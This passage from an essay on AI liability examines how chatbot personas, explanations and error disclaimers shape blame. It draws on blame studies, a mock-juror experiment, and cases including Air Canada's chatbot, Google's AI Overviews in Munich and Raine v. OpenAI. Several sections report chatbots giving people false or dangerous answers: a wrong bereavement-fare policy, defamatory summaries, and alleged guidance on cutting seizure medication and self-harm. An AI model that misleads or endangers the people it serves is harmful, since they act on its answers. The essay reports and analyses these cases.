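Lima and two of the same colleagues then tested part of the argument in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, which reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. Participants judged how much to blame an AI system that had made a harmful decision, its developers and its users. "Users" here means those who deployed the system, such as Ana's bank. Simple explanations did not change how much participants blamed any of them. When the explanation was plainly discriminatory, citing someone's race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more, but did not blame the AI more.

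In the other two studies, blame on developers depended mostly on how fair the decision seemed, while blame on users depended more on how harmful it seemed. Neither perception had much effect on blame for the AI, which depended on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine.

These results count against the prediction that a system looks more blameworthy when it gives reasons, at least when the reasons are simple and people read about them in a story. They don't test the claim about Ana. The research questions covered the AI, its developers and its users, but not the person affected by the decision, so the studies can't show whether "raise your income" makes a refusal look like the applicant's fault.

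The result for discriminatory explanations even gives some support to the worry about designers, because it suggests that what an explanation says matters more than whether one is given. A bank whose model relied on race would have a strong motive to show Ana the line about income instead.

Explanations may also make errors harder to catch. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people respond to wrong answers from AI, describes an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations alone led people to rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete.

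The pharmacy therefore can't assume that its explanation of the double dose gave the customer a better chance of catching the error, because it may have made her less inclined to question the answer.

### "AI can make mistakes"

A notice about errors is useful to someone who thinks a chatbot copies its answers from a checked database, but most people already know that chatbots make mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). They found that 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does. Most of these people would learn nothing new from a general notice, but it would put on record that checking was their job.

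Whether that is fair depends partly on what else the company tells them. Blanchard and colleagues point out that an organisation that posts a disclaimer usually also promotes its system as helpful and reliable, which discourages the doubt the disclaimer is meant to create. Tesla's drivers received a similar mix of warnings and encouragement.

Many people say they check AI output. Of the 890 who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer, 75% said they checked it at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never did. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% of participants said they always verified factual content. The real rates are probably lower, since people often overstate habits they think they should have. Some respondents also said they checked only when an answer looked suspicious, which can miss plausible errors such as a wrong dose.

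Experiments are less encouraging. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In a randomised trial by Yavuz Selim Kıyak and colleagues, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Jessica Bo and colleagues gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic and estimation problems. A permanent disclaimer and two other measures reduced overreliance in some conditions, but generally didn't help people rely on good advice and ignore bad advice.

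The people who most need a warning may be the least likely to act on it. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot gave them a wrong one.

More specific information seems to work better. In another experiment from the review, by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, people caught more errors in three kinds of task after reading where the system tended to fail. Kelley and colleagues' survey, in which respondents marked the words they liked and disliked in sample notices, also suggests this. Respondents preferred advice to double-check over reminders that AI makes mistakes, and several wanted to know how to check. But popularity is a poor test of a warning, since the same respondents liked being told that AI is "constantly improving", which wouldn't help anyone with a dose.

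The pharmacy could write: "This chatbot sometimes gets numbers wrong. Compare any dose with the leaflet in the box, or call our pharmacist on this number." This notice passes on what the developer told the pharmacy and gives the customer two ways to check. It also shows that the pharmacy knew about the problem, so she might reasonably ask why it lets the chatbot answer questions about doses at all. A vague notice wouldn't prompt that question, which may be one reason companies prefer it.

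All these studies measured what people did, or said they did, with an AI's answers. They give good reason to doubt that general notices prevent many errors. They don't show whether customers who have seen a notice blame themselves more for an error, or whether other people blame them more. The Path Model suggests that both would happen, since a notice gives the customer a duty to check.

### Google's defence in Munich

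In 2026, Google tried to use the public's knowledge of AI errors as a legal defence. The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. When users typed in the name of a Munich publisher's online shop, Google suggested adding the word "scam". The overview for that search began with "Yes" and associated the publisher and a related company with subscription traps and other shady practices. The AI had confused them with other businesses, and none of the pages it linked to made that connection.

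Google argued that the links showed users that the overview was based on other people's pages, that users could check those pages, and that they knew not to trust AI blindly. Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), rejected this argument in a judgment dated 28 May. The court was willing to accept that users can check and know they should, but it held that someone who makes a false statement is liable for it even if readers could have found out that it was false. German courts already treat newspapers this way when a front page makes a complete claim that people can understand without reading the article inside.

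The overview was also complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. The court added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if people had to follow every link. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents had likewise complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI". Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) cites research by the Pew Research Center in which people followed fewer links from Google searches that produced an AI summary.

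The ruling doesn't settle how much a notice would help the pharmacy. The false statements were about the publishers, who couldn't have protected themselves through a warning shown to readers, whereas the pharmacy's customer read the answer herself and could have checked it. The court also noted that the overview gave no hint that it might be unreliable, which leaves open how much a prominent warning would have helped Google. Its interim order forbids Google to repeat the statements. German law allows such an order without proof of fault, so the court didn't have to decide whether Google deserved blame.

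A Canadian case from 2024 is closer to the pharmacy's. Blanchard and colleagues write that a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The passenger, like the customer with the leaflet, had access to the correct information.

Warnings have helped a company in court in the United States. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist a summary of a lawsuit that falsely described the host as accused of embezzlement. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about its limits and the journalist had not believed the claim. The case would have been a harder test of the warnings if the journalist had believed the claim and acted on it.

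The format of an answer can matter too. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) compares the Munich judgment with one from Berlin four days later, in which Google won a trademark dispute over AI texts that recommended cheaper alternatives to branded perfumes. The Berlin court thought a reasonable user would see these texts as search results, partly because each statement linked to a matching result. Although the two courts applied different law, links that help users check an answer may also help a company argue that the answer isn't its own.

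Google said in June that it would appeal against the Munich ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). No decision on an appeal appears to have followed by early December. Meanwhile, a court in Aachen applied the Munich court's reasoning to Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, reports that AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. The doctor complained twice, but Google declined to act. The court remarked that Google would have discovered the statements were false if it had put his objections to its own AI. After the complaints, Google could check the answer far more easily than most readers could.

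### "Not a real person"

Most disclosure laws deal with the simpler question of whether people know they are talking to a machine. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. This duty has applied since August 2026. An amendment passed that summer gave companies more time to add machine-readable marks to the output of some existing systems but didn't postpone the rule for chatbots.

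California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly tell users it isn't. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours during a conversation that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Operators must have a procedure for conversations about suicide, and people injured by a violation can sue. The law doesn't apply to chatbots used only for customer service, so it probably wouldn't cover Rosie.

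Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, expanded its notices to users after Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of conversations with one of the characters. The notices state that the character is an AI and not a real person, and that users should treat what it says as fiction. An earlier notice had already reminded users that everything the characters said was made up. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that Sewell knew the character wasn't a real person and became attached to it anyway.

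One case can't show how well such notices work in general, but it fits Schwitzgebel and Sebo's example of the expressive face labelled "I am not sentient". In *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, Reinecke says the tendency to see minds in machines may be very hard to override, and similarly doubts that a disclaimer about mistakes can protect people from it. Reinecke places a key responsibility on developers, because their choices, such as whether a chatbot calls itself "I", affect how strong the tendency is.

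In November 2025, Character.AI went beyond changing its wording and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. A restriction like this doesn't depend on teenagers reading a notice and resisting a design that draws them in.

The notices also don't identify who is responsible. "Not a real person" rules out a human at the other end, but it doesn't mention the people who built the character, trained the model or decided who could use it. A user could conclude that the company is responsible, or that nobody is.

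### Must a system name who answers for harm?

Neither Article 50 nor California's companion-chatbot law requires a chatbot to name who is responsible for the harm it causes. The line "You are talking to an AI, not a human" could satisfy Article 50 and the basic notice requirement in California's law, even though it doesn't name a company.

Some other rules come closer. EU law has long required online services to give their name and contact details, so a customer in Germany should be able to find the pharmacy's address on its website, though not necessarily the developer's. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to put their name and address on the system, its packaging or its documentation, but the 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Documentation usually goes to the business that buys the system, so the public might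 never see it.

A different California law, in force since 2025, requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health and to explain how to reach a human. Messages reviewed by a licensed professional are exempt. The disclosure gives patients someone to contact, but that person may have had no part in the decision to use the AI and may not know who tested it.

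The best model may be an older US rule about loans. A lender that refuses someone credit must give its name and address, and must either state its main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. If the refusal was based on a credit report, the lender must also name the agency that supplied the report, state that the agency did not make the decision, and tell the applicant that she can dispute errors. Ana would therefore learn that the bank had refused her, where its information came from and how to correct it, instead of only being told to raise her income.

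A notice like this separates the company that supplied something from the company that decided how to use it, without declaring either of them guilty. The pharmacy's version could read: "Another company built the language model behind this chatbot. We decided to use it for questions about doses." The real notice would name the developer and explain how to complain to each company. Anthropic currently lets operators keep private which company's model they use, and a legal duty to name the developer would override that. The law would also need to cover cases where the two companies disagree about who decided what, because otherwise the pharmacy would be describing the developer's role as well as its own.

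## Does it matter whom users blame when courts decide who pays?

Forcing companies to name themselves is worthwhile only if it matters whom the customer blames, and sceptics doubt that it does. She can't sue Rosie, the pharmacy's chatbot, because a chatbot isn't a legal person and has no money. Any compensation has to come from the pharmacy, the developer or their insurers, and a judge will apply the same law to them whether she blames the chatbot or the companies. Sceptics therefore think blame-steering design matters much less than the rules on liability.

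Others reply that those rules don't help a customer who never makes a claim, and that someone who blames only Rosie or herself probably won't make one. If she does sue in the United States, a jury may decide how much of the fault was hers, and the jurors may react to Rosie as she did. Voters' ideas about who is at fault also influence which liability rules legislators pass.

### Air Canada's chatbot

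The sceptics' best-known case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for a refund within the deadline and exchanged emails with the airline for months. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada refused the refund.

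In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

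The decision is famous but has limited legal weight, because it doesn't bind other courts and Air Canada barely defended itself. An employee represented the company but never explained its argument about agents or produced the contract terms it relied on.

The website's wording also affected the result. Moffatt had to show that it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot, and Rivers found that it was, partly because nothing on the site indicated that one part was less accurate than another. A line asking customers to check every chatbot answer against the policy page might have made reasonable reliance harder to show. There would have been no case if Moffatt had blamed the chatbot and given up, but Moffatt kept a screenshot, blamed the airline and pursued a claim of C$880 without a lawyer.

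### What California and the EU have settled

California has since banned the argument that Rivers rejected. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether others were at fault.

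The section began as a bill called AB 316. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no example of a defendant who had won with the defence the bill prohibits. It cited Air Canada as a company that had tried, and quoted a news report that attributed Rivers's phrase about a separate legal entity to the airline itself. Two business groups objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text addresses this objection by listing the evidence that defendants may still use. One of the bill's supporters conceded that it did not make a victim's case easier to prove.

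If the pharmacy's customer sued in California, the pharmacy couldn't defend itself by saying that Rosie had acted alone. It could still say that the leaflet had the right dose, that a notice had told the customer to check every answer, and that the developer had built a model that was bad with numbers. The law therefore makes a persona less useful to a company in court, but it doesn't reduce the legal value of a warning. A company that wanted to protect itself through design would now do better to focus on notices.

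Nguyen and colleagues explain that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Under it, an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but needn't show that anyone was careless. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from either.

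Under the directive too, courts consider how a company presented its product when they decide whether it is defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A company that puts its own name on a product can count as the manufacturer. Courts can also reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so it may still help a company to persuade a court that the customer should have checked.

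It is unclear whether the directive covers a chatbot that states a wrong dose. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a newspaper containing incorrect health advice was not a defective product. Lawyers may now dispute whether a chatbot's wrong answer is a fault in the software or only bad information.

### From a harm to a lawsuit

Before any of these rules can help the customer, she has to realise that the chatbot's answer harmed her, blame somebody she can sue, and decide that a claim is worth the trouble. Rosie's apology could stop her at the second step. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

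People who sue can treat a chatbot as the wrongdoer and still hold its maker to account. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT planned how she should reduce the medicine that prevented her seizures, and that it was effectively practising medicine without a licence. People normally make that last accusation against a person, but the parents made it against ChatGPT while suing the company.

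In July 2026, lawyers told a California judge that the number of lawsuits blaming ChatGPT for suicides and other self-harm could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). So human-like conversation clearly doesn't prevent people from suing OpenAI. But a list of lawsuits leaves out everyone who blamed the chatbot or themselves and took no action. Most of these lawsuits also involve deaths or grave injuries, where families look hard for an explanation and lawyers are willing to take the case. If design discourages claims, the effect is probably greatest for losses like Moffatt's, which are too small to interest a lawyer.

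Some claims don't depend on injured users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026. Attorneys general can sue even if every user blames the chatbot. But voters elect most of them, so they have little reason to pursue a company that the public thinks did nothing wrong.

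Maggy Krell, the assemblywoman behind AB 316, said in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* that "AI has coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". She blamed AI, but her law stops companies from excusing themselves by doing the same. The Air Canada case involved less than C$1,000, but it became one of the arguments for the law because the press had reported it so widely. This suggests that public indignation about blame can affect legislation, although we can't tell from one bill how often it does.

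### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

A jury that divides fault can't assign any to an AI system. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, the mock-juror study by Nguyen and colleagues, examined what happens to the blame jurors would have assigned to the AI.

The researchers recruited 199 participants online, all Americans with at least a bachelor's degree, and trained them in the legal idea of fault. Each participant read two of four stories about harm involving generative AI. In one, an editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long passages for strangers, and the author loses a $100,000 book deal. In another, a man who hides his kidney condition ends up in hospital after he follows an AI system's diet plan and also fasts on a friend's advice. The other two involve a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and the loss of a business's data.

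The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that ran the AI, and the AI system itself.
2. They learned that the AI wasn't a legal person and couldn't be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned the rules that turn fault into money and divided it once more, while a calculator on the screen showed what each party would pay or receive.

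In the first phase, 69 of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both stories assigned some fault to the AI (the 36% mentioned earlier). Counting each participant's verdict on each story separately, 97 of 389 verdicts blamed the AI. When participants could no longer blame the AI, they often shifted part of its share to the victim or the user instead of the company. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and found it in either 73% or 27% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, depending on how they measured it.

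Three participants who judged the leaked novel show why the figures are so far apart. All three began with the same division of fault:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first phase | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror A, second phase | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Juror B, second phase | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror C, second phase | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company, so none of it went to the victim or the user. Juror B scaled up the other three shares proportionally to total 100. Juror C raised the victim's and the user's shares by much more than Juror B did, and lowered the company's.

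The 73% figure comes from comparing each verdict with Juror A's approach, which counts both B and C as leakage. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of 97 verdicts, and the victim took some of it in 40 of them. The 27% figure comes from comparing each verdict with B's approach, which counts only C. This comparison leaves out the two verdicts that had given the AI all the fault, because scaling up is impossible for them. Blame leaked in 26 of the remaining 95, and the victim took some of it in 13 of those.

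The higher figure makes sense only if the company ought to take all the AI's blame, as an employer does for an employee. Nguyen and colleagues don't commit to that view, and it doesn't fit all their stories. They wrote the kidnapping and diet stories so that the company played no part in causing the harm, and 25 of the 97 verdicts that blamed the AI came from those stories. A juror who declined to move the AI's share of the blame to the company in those cases was arguably right. The lower figure is better evidence that jurors treat victims and users unfairly, because a change like Juror C's needs some further justification.

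Even the 27% may be too high, because people who answer a question twice often change their answers slightly. The researchers reminded participants of their first answers, which should have reduced this effect. But no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from excluding the AI.

The study also can't show that a design costs victims money. Everyone read plain text about a system called GenAIZ, which had no face, apology or warning that the researchers could vary. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day gave the AI hardly any more fault, with correlations of about 0.1 that could easily be zero. Participants also didn't hear from lawyers or argue with other jurors. In the stories, the user and the victim were different people, but the pharmacy's customer is both. If jurors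 moved Rosie's share of the fault to either the user or the victim, it would count against the customer.

### A $100,000 loss

Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and jurors privately think that 40% of the fault lies with the operator, 30% with the victim and 30% with the AI. The jurors can't assign fault to the AI in their verdict. Most US states reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault, and many of them deny compensation entirely if that share reaches a set limit. The last column uses a limit of 50%.

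| Where the AI's 30% goes | Operator's fault | Victim's fault | Victim recovers, no limit | Victim recovers, barred at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the operator | 70% | 30% | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| To both, in proportion | 57% | 43% | $57,000 | $57,000 |
| To the victim | 40% | 60% | $40,000 | $0 |

The facts of the case are the same in every row. A few states still refuse compensation to anyone even slightly at fault, so this victim would get nothing in those states, however jurors divided the AI's share.

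The example also shows when a persona would matter. Earlier, Rosie's face raised the chatbot's share of 100 points from 10 to 30 and lowered the pharmacy's from 54 to 42. If jurors had to leave out the chatbot and scaled up the remaining shares, the pharmacy would bear 60% with or without the face, so the payment wouldn't change. The face would cost the customer money only if jurors moved some of the chatbot's extra points to her.

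Jurors might soften the harshest outcomes. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research finding that real juries are less likely to assign a victim more than half the fault in states that bar compensation above 50% than in states without a limit, although the states may differ in other ways. In the third phase of their own study, mock jurors rarely moved a verdict across a legal threshold after learning about it. They did so in 10 of 258 verdicts, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who learned only about rules without thresholds. One juror reduced a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to secure compensation, and called it "a small adjustment". Nobody who crossed a threshold gave the money as a reason.

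Nguyen and colleagues propose that a victim should be able to collect full compensation from any company or user that was careless with generative AI. This would help when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay, but not when the blame goes only to the victim, as it did in about a quarter of the verdicts that had blamed the AI.

Courts could also treat the AI as they treat an employee. In a Pennsylvania case, a jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%, and the court added the two together. The combined 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold, so the employer could have to pay everyone's share. A similar rule for AI would produce the first row of the table every time, and sceptics could then fairly say that jurors' feelings about Rosie didn't matter. But jurors would first have to write down a share for the AI, and seeing the AI on the form might encourage them to blame it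 more.

### "Misuse" and the Raine case

Section 1714.46 doesn't stop a company from blaming its user. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and they asked for a jury trial.

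OpenAI answered in November 2025. According to TechSpot, the company said that Adam's own "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm, and that he had broken its terms. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that the company also cited his statements that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

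Defence lawyers usually plead every argument they might need later, so the list of kinds of misuse reveals less than it seems to. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI expressed sympathy for the family and said the complaint quoted selected parts of chats that needed more context. It filed the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

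Adam's long history of suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI cites in its defense, bears on whether ChatGPT caused his death at all, so a court has to consider it. OpenAI's terms of use are much weaker grounds for blaming him, because few people read such terms and a teenager in a crisis is badly placed to follow them. As the American regulator pointed out about Autopilot, misuse that a manufacturer could have foreseen doesn't rule out a defect.

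Either side could use the 100 referrals or the pharmacy's notice about errors as evidence. The referrals may show that the safeguards worked as OpenAI intended, but they may also show that the system detected danger more than 100 times and still carried on the conversation.

A human-like design may even increase a company's liability. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. People may expect more care from a chatbot that seems to understand them. In a petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), other families say that features such as mannerisms that convey "human-like empathy" made users dependent on ChatGPT. If a jury agrees, those features would be part of the defect, and OpenAI would find it harder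 to call the dependence misuse.

No jury seems to have considered these arguments yet. In February 2026, a judge in San Francisco grouped the Raines' case with 11 others and paused them all until a new judge could take over. OpenAI had supported the grouping and Adam's father had opposed it. According to Swift, the litigation could last for years.

OpenAI has used a related defence in Florida, where a woman is suing it over a mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. California's law would allow that argument too, because the argument concerns what the company could foresee and doesn't claim that the AI acted alone.

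### Evidence from real claims and verdicts

To find out whether design affects who sues, researchers would need records of people who suffered a loss, including those who never complained. Companies hold most of these records, in chat logs and customer files. If an operator removed a persona on a known date, researchers could compare how many customers with similar losses filed claims before and after. They would need to check that the operator hadn't also changed its refund policy or safety testing. Insurers' files would help with larger losses, because most claims settle before trial, usually for undisclosed amounts.

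Verdicts would show how courts turn fault into damages. The jury in Benavides divided fault between a driver and Tesla, but there seems to be no comparable verdict against a chatbot company. In the nearest cases, juries in New Mexico and California found major social media platforms liable for harm to young users in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute before another round of trials in California, in which the companies and the teenagers suing them argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. A judge's ruling on such evidence could affect whom jurors blame much more than a chatbot's face would.

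Real verdicts will also be hard to compare, because cases about chatbots with personas will differ in many other ways from cases about chatbots without them. Mock trials could isolate the persona's effect. Each group of jurors would hear the same witnesses and lawyers in the pharmacy case, see either Rosie's apology or the plain reply as an exhibit, and then deliberate without the option to blame the chatbot. Another group could divide the fault twice, with the chatbot as an option both times, to show how much people change their answers anyway.

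If a customer can recover damages whatever her share of the fault, each percentage point of fault that moves to her in a $100,000 case costs her $1,000. If her average compensation were nearly the same with both exhibits, and customers who dealt with Rosie were just as likely to claim, the sceptics would be right about compensation. Even then, she might be paid and still have the satisfaction gap that Ungless and colleagues describe. If she received several thousand dollars less because jurors had seen Rosie apologise, the choice of persona would affect what companies pay, even though no court can order a chatbot to pay.
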